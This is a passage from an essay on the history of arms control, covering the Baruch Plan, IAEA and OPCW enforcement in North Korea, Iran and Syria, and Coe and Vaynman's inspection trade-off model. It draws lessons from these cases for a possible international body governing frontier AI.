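The archival evidence suggests the decisive obstacle was that neither government would accept being without the bomb. Stalin started a crash programme to build one in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and the work continued throughout the talks. Gromyko said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman refused to eliminate American weapons without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not develop its own. The United States was sending its soldiers home, and many officials saw the bomb as their defence against a Soviet invasion of Europe. They also expected the American monopoly to last for years.

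The crash programme is stronger evidence than Gromyko's memory. The offer of inspection bodies is harder to interpret, because the cables record what Stalin approved but not what he would have let inspectors see. Holloway argues that even if Stalin thought agreement impossible or undesirable, it made sense for him to offer a reasoned alternative, because he wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly.

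Historians disagree about whether the Baruch Plan could have succeeded. Zaidi and Dafoe think it would have failed for any of several reasons. Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Historians also disagree about whether Baruch was sincere. Shane Maddock has called the plan a propaganda ploy, while others think Baruch was trying to protect the United States in case the Soviet Union broke its word. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that Boudreaux and colleagues explain the failure differently, arguing that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. This is compatible with the archival evidence, because a government that expects a rule to keep it in second place has good reason to want its own bomb.

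The episode supports Mearsheimer's view that the strongest states will not create a committee able to restrain them. It doesn't show that such a committee would have failed once it was running, since the committee never existed.

### From a finding to a penalty

The committees that states did create are weaker. IAEA inspectors report to a board of 35 governments, which can refer a violation to the Security Council. The Council can then impose sanctions or authorise force. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains that the agency itself can only supply information. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) also depends on the Security Council for compulsory penalties.

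In 1992, IAEA inspectors found that the plutonium North Korea had declared did not match their samples. North Korea refused them access to two suspected waste sites, and in April 1993 the IAEA board referred the case to the Security Council. The Council only called on North Korea to cooperate, partly because China opposed sanctions.

The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea, which agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze. The freeze lasted until 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the agreement collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board referred the case again in February 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions until October 2006, five days after North Korea's first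 nuclear test.

Those sanctions grew much tougher over the next decade, but North Korea kept its weapons. In March 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean ammunition for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions. Enforcement therefore failed at the Security Council twice, first because the Council would not act before the bomb existed and later because a permanent member stopped supporting the penalties. The most effective restraint was the freeze, which rested on a bargain between two governments and on inspectors' evidence that it was holding.

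The process went further with Iran. The IAEA board found in 2005 that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, and between 2006 and 2010 the Security Council imposed several rounds of sanctions, with Russian and Chinese support. Iran kept enriching uranium. In 2015, after the United States and Europe had added much harsher sanctions, Iran accepted strict limits and more intrusive inspections. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it was keeping to the main limits. The United States, a permanent member of the Security Council, nevertheless left the agreement in 2018, and no committee could make it return. Iran began exceeding the limits the following year.

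The 2015 agreement included an unusual way around the veto. If a party complained of a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to bring sanctions back, but not to prevent their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September despite Russian and Chinese opposition. Russia and China, both large trading partners of Iran, said that the step had no legal force, and the procedure could not make them apply the sanctions.

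By then other governments had used force. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA board again found Iran in violation, by 19 votes to three with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran the next day, after long preparation, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites nine days later. The Security Council had authorised neither attack. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors lost track of its stock of highly enriched uranium. In 2026 the United States fought the larger war in which Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. The inspectors' findings had given governments a common basis for sanctions and diplomacy, but the committee did not control whether they used force or what happened to the inspections afterwards.

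Syria is the clearest example of a committee working while the great powers agree and failing when they don't. In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. Russia and the United States then agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the treaty banning them, the Security Council endorsed the plan, and international teams removed about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. The threat of American force probably explains why President Assad agreed, but the inspectors made it possible to carry out the plan during a civil war.

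Syria had not declared everything, and chemical attacks continued. In 2015 the Security Council unanimously created a Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to determine who was responsible. It blamed the Syrian government for several attacks and the Islamic State group for others. In October 2017 it found the government responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia, Syria's ally, rejected the mechanism's methods and vetoed its renewal three times in less than a month, and it closed that November. Earlier that year Russia and China had also vetoed sanctions over chemical attacks.

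The OPCW's members got around part of this obstacle. In 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself identify those responsible, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. These steps restored the investigation but not the penalties. Syria's government offered to help inspectors find what Assad had hidden only after he was overthrown in December 2024.

In all three cases inspectors found violations, and the process usually failed when governments had to act on them. None of the three countries was a great power. If the United States or China broke a limit on AI, it could veto a Security Council response itself. Governments show little sign of building even the weaker kind of body for AI, since *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) finds no political appetite for anything as elaborate as the IAEA.

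### Appointments and votes

Most international committees consist of governments, not the wise individuals serving humanity whom people often picture when they propose a benevolent committee. Of the 35 seats on the IAEA board, 13 go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's full membership elects the other 22. Their delegates are diplomats who vote as their governments instruct, and a government can replace a delegate who puts humanity's interests above its own. Such a board can serve the common good only when enough governments think doing so suits them.

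Independent experts avoid some of this problem. The UN Secretary-General appointed the leaders of the Syrian investigation, and they did not take instructions from governments. Their independence may have made their findings more convincing to countries with no stake in the war, but it did not persuade Russia. Independence does little to reassure a state that distrusts the appointment process. Skobel'tsyn expected that any organisation controlling atomic energy would in practice be American, because the United States and its allies dominated the UN. A committee on AI would face similar suspicion, since many of the people best able to judge frontier systems work for the companies that build them.

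The voting rule determines which kind of failure is more likely. Under unanimity, any member can block a decision to protect itself or an ally. If each of 35 governments had an independent 10% chance of objecting to a proposal, only about 2.5% of proposals would pass. If only five members had vetoes, as on the Security Council, about 59% would pass. Governments do not object at random, however, and the most important votes are those in which a permanent member has an ally to protect.

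A majority can decide more quickly, but the states it outvotes may refuse to cooperate. Their refusal is tolerable when they are weak or their cooperation isn't needed, as with the OPCW's decision to identify attackers. It is much more serious when the outvoted state is one of the few that own the technology. A committee on frontier AI that outvoted both the United States and China would have almost nobody to carry out its decision.

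Governments might accept being outvoted if they thought the committee had a right to decide. The Security Council has a weak claim to that right, because its permanent seats still belong to the main victors of the Second World War, and India has none. A committee dominated by the leading AI powers would have a similarly weak claim. Giving every country an equal vote would look fairer, but the leading powers would be less likely to accept the committee's decisions. Whether countries think the committee has a right to decide matters because sanctions work only if countries that had no say in them also enforce them.

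### The danger of a committee with force

A committee with enough force to make the United States or China obey would have to be able to defeat a nuclear power, and everyone else would then depend on the good behaviour of whoever controlled it. Dafoe's warning that an authority above the great powers could end in global tyranny applies most directly to this kind of committee. Even benevolent founders could not choose all their successors, and a single government might take control of it.

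The debate over the Baruch Plan showed how an attempt to create such an authority might start a war. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that Washington give Moscow an ultimatum to accept the plan or face atomic attacks on its nuclear plants. Eliot was not in government, and Truman did not follow his advice. But a committee can control the weapons of a great power that refuses to join only if somebody is willing to force that power to comply.

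As a partial safeguard, the advisers under Acheson and Lilienthal proposed spreading the Authority's plants among many countries, hoping to prevent any one state from gaining too much if the organisation broke down. A similar body for AI could divide its data centres among its members, but the models would be harder to divide, because anyone with a copy of a finished model's files and enough chips could run it. An authority that alone held the most capable models might also keep increasing its lead over the governments meant to supervise it.

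This objection is strong against a committee that owns the technology or commands an army, but much weaker against one that only inspects and reports. Sceptics sometimes argue both that committees are too weak to matter and that they are too dangerous to create, and each criticism can be right about a different kind of committee.

### What members can do with a finding

An inspecting committee doesn't need to punish anyone itself if its work makes the members more likely to punish cheating. The repeated game from the discussion of mutual restraint shows how much difference this can make. In that game, restraint yielded 3 a year, cheating yielded 5 once and then 1 a year, and punishment was certain. Suppose instead that the others might not punish the cheat, who would then keep getting 5 a year.

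Let *r* be the chance that they respond, and *w*, as before, the weight on next year's payoff. Cheating is then worth

5 + *w*(5 − 4*r*)/(1 − *w*),

and restraint is worth 3/(1 − *w*). Restraint is at least as good as cheating when *r* × *w* is 0.5 or more.

The chance of a response, *r*, is the chance that the others establish the violation multiplied by the chance that they then act. Suppose they would act on 90% of the violations they establish. If they could establish only half of all violations, *r* would be 0.45, and no government that discounts the future would have enough reason to comply. If a committee raised that share to 90%, *r* would be 0.81, and a government that gave next year's payoff a weight of at least about 0.62 would comply, even though the committee had used no force.

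But if the members acted only half the time, even perfect inspection could not raise *r* above 0.5, and no government that discounts the future would comply. The numbers are invented, but they fit the difference between the Syrian disarmament of 2013 and the later attacks. In 2013 Assad had good reason to expect a response if he refused to disarm. By 2017 investigators could establish what had happened, but he could rely on Russia to block the Security Council.

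A committee has some influence over whether governments are willing to act. Governments often avoid a difficult decision by saying that the facts are unclear, which is harder once inspectors have published their evidence. Members can also act outside the committee. In January 2017 the United States imposed sanctions on 18 Syrian officials, citing the joint investigators' findings, although the Security Council had not punished anyone.

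A committee can also influence when governments have to deal with a dispute. The IAEA's regular reports bring a dispute back to its board every few months, so governments can't easily let it drop. The 30-day limit in the Iran agreement went further, because sanctions would return if governments did nothing. Baruch wanted penalties agreed in advance for a similar reason.

None of this can restrain a powerful member that has already made up its mind. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 although UN inspectors had not found the weapons it said were there. A shared account of the facts matters most to governments that are undecided, or that would respond to cheating but are not sure it has happened.

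An AI agreement between the United States and China might need less from a committee than the cases of North Korea, Iran and Syria did. In those cases, distant governments had to agree to take on the burden of punishing someone else's violation. If either the United States or China broke a limit on training, the other would be the injured party and could resume its own training without asking the Security Council. As Wallace argued in 1946, a veto cannot stop the other parties to a treaty from responding to a violation. The committee would have to convince only the injured government that a violation had occurred, and that government would already have a strong interest in finding out.

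## Why inspection can itself endanger a state

A government could prove to a rival that it is keeping an agreement by admitting inspectors to every base, factory and laboratory. Fear of secret cheating therefore can't explain, by itself, why states so rarely agree to limit their arms.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also see enough to help an attacker. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons can also reveal how to attack the base, or what other forces are there. They call this the transparency-security trade-off. Where it is severe, any inspection thorough enough to reassure one side is too dangerous for the other, and both go on arming at great expense. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and two rivals who could foresee the result of an arms race would do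 better to agree on that result and save the money.

### A deal without inspectors

Coe and Vaynman's model has two states, one that might arm and one that watches it. In each period, the watching state either takes a costly action, such as attacking or building up its own forces, or offers a division of whatever the two are disputing. The other state chooses whether to allow inspection and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it decides in secret whether to invest in arms. Under a deal, that state doesn't arm, and the watching state rewards it with better offers until the watching state detects cheating.

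Suppose the first state stays closed. The watching state then has only its national technical means, which are its own satellites, sensors and intelligence. A deal is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V].

- δ is the weight a government gives to the next period, the part that *w* played in the earlier games.
- λ is the chance that one period's investment produces the new weapon.
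- τ is the chance that the watching state detects an investment that has not yet succeeded.
- k is the cost of investing for one period.
- S is the value that the deal saves the two states together, compared with what they would get if it collapsed.
- W is what the arming state can expect once it has the weapon.
- V is what it can expect if the deal collapses before then.

The left side is the expected loss from cheating, which is the reward for compliance multiplied by the chance of forfeiting it, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

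With δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, k = 0.1, S = 2 and W − V = 6, the temptation is −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 6, or 0.47. The left side is 0.19 + 1.71τ, so the detection chance τ must be at least 0.28/1.71, or about 0.16 per period. This requirement is modest. At that level, a state that cheated in every period would still have about a 40% chance of finishing its weapon before anyone caught it, but the likely loss would be enough to deter it. If the weapon were quicker to build, with λ = 0.2, the required detection chance would rise to about 0.43.

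Coe and Vaynman expect cyberweapons to be harder to limit in this way than warships of similar effect, which fits Dafoe's point that cyberweapons are hard to detect.

### A deal with inspectors

If satellites and spies detect too little, the arming state can open itself to inspection and raise τ. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors reveal nothing else of military use, some level of inspection will always support a deal. They claim this holds even for a state that could quickly build a decisive weapon. They reason that with perfect inspection, the victim would know at once if the state started building and could respond as well as it could have without a deal.

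That claim offers no reassurance about breakout, because its proof assumes periods so short that a cheat has little chance of success before the other side can react. In the worked example, even perfect detection fails to support a deal once λ exceeds about 0.35. A watching state that honours the deal gives up the option of acting first, and a fast enough cheat can exploit this.

Inspection that does reveal military secrets adds a second condition:

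1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

Here X is what the watching state could expect from attacking, or from an arms race, while its rival is open to inspection. The left side adds up the least that each state would accept, which is X for the watching state and the value of expelling the inspectors and arming openly for its rival. The right side is the total value of the disputed stakes, which are worth 1 in each period and 20 altogether when δ is 0.95. If the left side is larger, no division of the stakes can satisfy both states.

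In the same example, let W be 10 and V be 4, and suppose the watching state could expect 14 from attacking a closed rival. The second condition then holds only if X is at most about 15.5, so the deal fails if inspection raises the value of an attack by more than about 1.5.

Now suppose that satellites alone give a detection chance of 0.05, and that each extra percentage point gained through inspection adds 0.05 to what the watching state would get from an attack and takes the same amount from its victim. Any detection chance between about 0.21 and 0.35 will support a deal. But if each point adds and takes 0.2 instead, a detection chance of 0.16 makes an attack worth 16.2, which is over the limit. That chance is also no longer enough to deter cheating. The watching state now wants more for itself and has less left to reward compliance, so the required detection chance rises to about 0.29.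 No level of inspection is then both high enough to deter cheating and low enough to keep the value of an attack within the limit.

The severity of the trade-off depends on what inspectors must see and what else is kept at the same sites. Inspectors enforcing a ban on making plutonium and enriched uranium would mainly visit a few large plants, while enforcing a ban on turning that material into bombs could take them to many military bases. The trade-off is also worse for a secretive state, which has more to lose from any visit.

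Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq after 1991, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. The arms races in these cases made up almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. That share shows how important the cases are, but nobody has estimated how much of the arming the trade-off caused.

### Iraq after 1991

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. The IAEA and a new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, carried out the inspections. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, explains that Iraq had the burden of proof and that the Council tied the lifting of sanctions to Iraq's disarmament. According to the association's *Disarming Iraq*, the inspectors eliminated most of the prohibited capabilities even without full cooperation. Iraq had suspended its programmes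 by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

The United States could not confirm this from outside. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war and most of its biological programme for years afterwards. Inspectors learned what it had hidden only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing these weapons, based almost entirely on assumption.

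Thorough inspection would have endangered Saddam personally, because the United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security office that concealed the weapons programmes also guarded him, so inspectors who investigated the concealment would learn how he was protected. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, report that Iraq obstructed almost no inspections except at sites like these. In captured recordings, Saddam's officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide.

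Fear of exposure fits the recordings and the pattern of obstruction better than what had been the usual explanation, that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons. Koblentz found no evidence for that explanation and plenty against it. Coe and Vaynman's further claim, that there would have been no war without the trade-off, is harder to accept. Saddam and his advisers came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions, which would have discouraged cooperation even if inspection had been harmless. The inspectors also threatened Saddam more than Iraq, whereas the sceptics' premise is about the survival of states.

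### Land disarmament between the wars

In the 1920s and early 1930s the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies and newspapers could count in the shipyards, but they never agreed to limit armies or air forces. A country with conscription could expand a small army quickly, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Nobody could have told from a distance whether a government was complying with limits on these forces.

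After the First World War, the victors used inspectors on the ground to supervise Germany's disarmament, and both Britain and France thought this had worked. France insisted on similar inspection in any general agreement on land or air forces.

Britain refused because, according to its internal papers, it feared that inspection would expose its military weakness. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty to help defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that France would stop relying on this promise if it saw what the head of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". The United States similarly worried that Japan might learn too much about American defences in the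 Philippines.

These papers are unusually good evidence because ministers and admirals wrote them for each other. They show that a state can be in danger if others learn it is weak, and that its government may want to hide the weakness from a friendly state as much as from an enemy.

There are other explanations for the pattern. Governments might have tried to limit offensive weapons but not defensive ones. The online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* finds little support for this in the British and American records, and notes that each delegation tended to call its own weapons defensive. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) gives the idea more weight, pointing out that the League of Nations' disarmament conference made offensive arms a high priority. France also wanted inspectors to make sure Germany remained weaker, which Germany had reason to object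 to even if the inspectors learned no secrets.

### On-site inspection in the Cold War

A CIA estimate from 1951 described almost exactly the trade-off in the model. The agency wrote that more thorough inspection would make it harder for the Soviet Union to conceal its forces, but would increase "the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". It expected the Soviet Union to "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research, and the United States to gain more from seeing general conditions inside a closed country.

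The Soviet Union usually refused inspection and called it espionage. It rejected President Eisenhower's 1955 proposal that each country let the other fly over its territory, and in 1957 it rejected inspectors for a nuclear test ban. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because the two sides could not agree on how to verify a ban on them. Yet in 1959 the Soviet Union accepted inspection in Antarctica, where it had no military secrets to protect, which suggests that it did not object to inspectors on principle.

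In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with inspectors to check. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately decided that they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own factories either. In 1972 the two governments signed the first strategic arms agreement, SALT I, which relied on each side's own surveillance, called "national technical means", instead of inspectors. New satellites could count launchers but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines.

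Coe and Vaynman credit the satellites for the different outcome, but they note that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States. By 1972 the Soviets had largely caught up, so the comparison can't show whether better satellites or a more equal balance made the agreement possible.

Satellites were less useful for monitoring mobile missiles, which could move at night. In the talks that led to the 1987 INF Treaty, the United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". Its officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights at American plants working on stealth technology and radar. The eventual arrangement was much narrower. One Soviet factory made a banned missile and a permitted one that looked very similar, so American engineers designed an X-ray sensor for the factory gate. It could distinguish the two missiles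 without anyone opening the canisters.

The United States was not always the more open side. It sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe for itself, expecting the Soviet Union to refuse and take the blame. In 1991, after discovering a huge secret Soviet biological weapons programme, it opposed stronger monitoring of the treaty banning such weapons, mainly to protect its own biodefence work. The insincere proposals make the record harder to interpret, because governments that quarrelled over inspectors might not have wanted any agreement. The internal documents are therefore more convincing evidence than the public refusals.

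### Letting someone else look

A committee could ease the trade-off by inspecting on both states' behalf. Its staff would see whatever they needed but report only whether each state was complying. Coe and Vaynman think this could remove the problem entirely if both states trusted the inspectors to report cheating and keep everything else secret. The committee would need no force of its own, but it would need to keep out spies, which UNSCOM failed to do.

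In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, Egel and Vaynman (2021) also think that a body like the IAEA could help if states trusted it with their secrets. They add that governments can change their minds about how much secrecy they need. Early in the Cold War, Soviet leaders feared that openness would expose military sites and make their own citizens doubt the Soviet system, but by the mid-1980s they were less worried. With technical methods that let inspectors check AI without seeing its secrets, neither state would have to trust the inspectors as much.

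Another solution is to inspect less. Under the 2015 agreement with Iran, inspectors closely monitored reactors and centrifuge plants but had no easy access to military bases, where a visit might have given the United States useful targets. Critics wanted more access, but Coe and Vaynman reply that Iran might have rejected a more transparent deal as too dangerous, and that imperfect monitoring may be enough. The model would also predict Iran's suspension of cooperation with the IAEA after the attacks of June 2025, since openness is more dangerous when an attack is likely, though anger could also explain it.

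### When rivals do agree

In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman asks why rivals sometimes overcome these obstacles. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. Her count includes terms that victors imposed on the defeated, such as the Treaty of Versailles. She assumes that rivals can benefit from mutual restraint and doesn't try to convince those who deny it, so the book is more useful for understanding when agreements happen than for judging whether the sceptics are right.

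Vaynman argues that agreements become more likely when a government grows less sure what its rival wants, often because of political change inside the rival country, such as a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or mass protests. Suppose a government believes there is a 90% chance that its rival would cheat. It has little reason to accept intrusive inspection for a 10% chance of a worthwhile deal. If a change of leadership lowers its estimate of cheating to 60%, it still expects cheating, but the chance of a worthwhile deal has risen to 40%. With heavy monitoring, the government may accept that gamble, which Vaynman calls "risking".

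Friendlier states can reach an agreement by "hedging". They may have been restraining themselves informally. When one of them becomes less predictable, they put the arrangement in writing and add light monitoring, such as exchanging reports. In both situations, governments sign because they have doubts, whereas the usual view is that they must trust each other first.

Vaynman's main example is the INF Treaty. In September 1987, President Reagan met his advisers in Miami to settle the rest of the draft, starting with how much verification to demand. His advisers disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate. Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had meanwhile been studying Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. Vaynman also examines the 1979 peace between Egypt and Israel, which followed food riots in Egypt and a change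 of government in Israel. Her other cases are the 1999 Lahore Declaration between India and Pakistan and the 2015 agreement with Iran.

This explanation is hard to separate from a simpler one, that new leaders sometimes want different things. Gorbachev, for example, did change Soviet policy. Vaynman answers that governments are usually bad at judging such changes at the time, so they respond to the possibility of change before they know whether it is real. If she is right, Washington and Beijing could sign an agreement on AI without first trusting each other, but a later change of leadership could make either of them doubt it.

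### Other reasons for the rarity of agreements

Coe and Vaynman argue that hawks object to agreements because monitoring is too weak, and that monitoring is too weak because of the trade-off. If inspection were harmless, governments could accept as much of it as the most suspicious faction wanted. Many earlier scholars instead thought domestic politics was the main obstacle, because hawks at home would reject any agreement.

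This works for hawks who would be satisfied by evidence, but some people oppose any agreement with a rival. Coe and Vaynman's own Soviet evidence also shows domestic resistance to inspection that came largely from officials protecting their own positions. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeev, objected that inspectors in Europe would discover how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions were and "see all that shame". The political leaders overruled him. They had concluded that inspection would embarrass the armed forces without much affecting the balance of power, and it might even help Gorbachev supervise the generals.

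Maurer argues that governments use arms control for advantage as well as for disarmament or stability, seeking terms that restrict a rival more than themselves. This suggests another obstacle, since two governments both seeking an advantage may never get as far as discussing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a government set on superiority should prefer to get it cheaply by writing the likely result of an arms race into a treaty.

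But for that to work, both governments must expect roughly the same result. In the model, each state knows everything about the other except whether it is secretly arming, and one side makes take-it-or-leave-it offers. These assumptions rule out the long struggle over terms that Fearon describes. An American government that expects to win an AI race and a Chinese government that expects to catch up would find it hard to agree on the terms of such a treaty, however safe the inspections were.

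The model also assumes that the watching state responds to whatever it detects. If it acted on only half of the cheating it detected, the detection chance required in the worked example without inspectors would double to about 0.33.

Governments do sometimes tolerate violations. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The United States stayed in the treaty and negotiated new ones, although Soviet violations remained unresolved until 1989. Egel and Vaynman see this as evidence that cheating need not destroy arms control. They argue that an agreement can remain useful even when one party is breaking it, because it still provides information. For example, the United States doubted Russia's compliance with the Open Skies Treaty from at least 2010, but observation flights under the treaty helped it respond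 to Russian activities in Ukraine in 2014.

A sceptic could reply that the Soviet Union cheated for years and kept the benefits of the agreement. The radar is also a weak test of what a government would do if its survival were at stake, because one radar did not change the balance of power and the United States could safely wait.

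## What became of arms limits when rivalry sharpened

Arms limits are harder to keep when a party is at war or expects to be soon. Since 1899, rival governments have accepted limits on gas, submarines, battleships, germ weapons, missiles and mines. Some broke these limits in secret and others openly withdrew from them, but a few kept them even while facing defeat.

### Gas and submarines

In 1899 the powers meeting at The Hague promised not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. Germany, France and Russia joined, and Britain followed in 1907. The declaration limited only use, so states could still study and make gas. It provided for no inspectors or penalties, though soldiers would notice a violation.

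By early 1915 the armies on the Western Front were deadlocked in trenches. On 22 April, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German troops opened more than 5,000 cylinders and let the wind carry about 150 tonnes of chlorine into the French lines. German officials argued that a cylinder is not a projectile, and that French troops had already used tear gas. Britain released chlorine at Loos five months later. By 1918 gas had killed or injured roughly a million people.

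Germany was not close to defeat in April 1915. Its generals treated the attack as an experiment and had too few reserves nearby to exploit the gap it made. The rule therefore failed under less pressure than the sceptics' argument requires.

Between the wars, governments tried to stop submarines from sinking merchant ships without warning. Under the London Naval Treaty of 1930 and a protocol of 1936, a submarine had to put a merchant ship's passengers and crew in a place of safety before sinking it. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the sea was calm enough and land or another ship was near. Germany joined the protocol in 1936.

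A submarine that surfaces to stop a merchant ship loses its main protection, and it has no room for the ship's crew. Britain made the rules even harder to follow by arming its merchant ships and telling them to report submarines by radio. German submarines entered the war in September 1939 under orders to obey the rules, although one commander sank the liner *Athenia* on the day Britain declared war. Germany then lifted the restrictions step by step, and by August 1940 its submarines could attack almost any ship around Britain without warning.

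Scharre and Lamberth (2022) blame this failure on how hard the rules were to obey in combat. Their study, *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, compares many past limits and was written for the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank. The explanation suits Germany better than the United States, which ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor and never tried to follow the rules there. But the explanation does apply to one limit on using AI, the Pentagon's policy of keeping a human "in the loop". Even the policy's supporters conceded that it would fail when a response must be instant.

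### Why armies in Europe did not use gas again

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned using gas but not making or storing it. Britain, France and the Soviet Union reserved the right to retaliate with gas if attacked with it, so they had promised only not to use it first. All the main powers in Europe had gas during the Second World War. Germany also had nerve agents, which the Allies had not discovered.

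With few exceptions, the powers fighting in Europe in the Second World War did not use chemical weapons against each other's armies. In 1940 Britain planned to spray German troops with mustard gas if they landed on its beaches, but Germany never invaded. In July 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs to study gas attacks on German cities, and they advised against it, partly because Germany would retaliate. Germany kept its nerve agents in storage even as it collapsed in 1945. Hitler's experts had told him, wrongly, that the Allies probably had them too.

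Fear of retaliation explains this restraint better than respect for the protocol. Italy had ratified the protocol but used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, and Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas in China. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate in kind. Germany murdered prisoners with poison gas in its camps but did not use it on the battlefield. Scharre and Lamberth conclude more generally that fear of reprisal, not international disapproval, restrains armies in wartime.

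Jeffrey Legro gave more weight to military habits in *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), which compared gas, submarine warfare and the bombing of cities in the Second World War. He found that a country's restraint depended heavily on how its armed forces already preferred to fight. The German navy had planned to attack merchant shipping, whereas no major army in Europe had built its plans around gas.

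Britain in 1940 and Germany in 1945 feared for their survival, yet neither used gas against the other, which comes close to refuting the strong form of the sceptical claim. But the enemy's stocks of gas probably deterred each of them more than the Geneva Protocol did. The protocol helped by setting a limit that everyone could recognise, because "no gas" is much clearer than any agreement on how much gas would be tolerable.

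### Fleets in fixed ratios

The Washington treaty of 1922 limited the total battleship tonnage of the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each, a ratio of about 5:5:3:1.67:1.67. Scharre and Lamberth say a primary motive was to avoid a costly naval race. The treaty also barred the United States, Britain and Japan from building new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which made it harder for the United States to attack Japan and for Japan to attack American possessions.

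The treaty set no limit on the number of cruisers, so the powers competed in those instead. The London treaty of 1930 extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and gave Japan a somewhat better ratio in some smaller ships. Governments reported their new ships and checked on each other without inspectors. Japan and Italy built heavy cruisers over the 10,000-ton limit, some by more than a tenth. But cheating on the number of battleships was impractical because they were so large and so few.

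Many Japanese officers believed that a fleet 60% as large as America's could not stop an attack across the Pacific. After the army seized Manchuria in 1931, relations with the United States worsened and these officers gained influence. Japan demanded equality, and in December 1934 it gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. It walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936, and the limits lapsed at the end of that year. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed.

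This supports Mearsheimer's view that arms treaties last while they match the distribution of power and the ambitions behind it. But the treaty changed what states built in the meantime. The US Navy stopped work on the battleship *Washington* when she was about three-quarters complete and sank her as a target in 1924.

### The secret Soviet germ weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, making and stockpiling germ weapons, but it has no inspectors. During the Cold War, a government that suspected a violation could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had renounced its own germ weapons in 1969, partly because officials thought a country with nuclear weapons had little use for them.

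The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and expanded its own biological weapons programme at about the same time. An organisation called Biopreparat ran much of the work under cover of civilian research, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but could not prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

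The Soviet biological weapons program is the best historical support for the premise that other states cannot easily see a violation. A laboratory that grows dangerous microbes for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons, and a similar problem arises with AI. The program is weaker evidence of what states do when their survival is at stake, because the United States had given up the weapons. Former participants have said they assumed the Americans were secretly continuing. If they really believed this, inspections in both countries might have corrected the mistake, but the Soviet Union usually opposed inspection.

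### Missiles and missile defences

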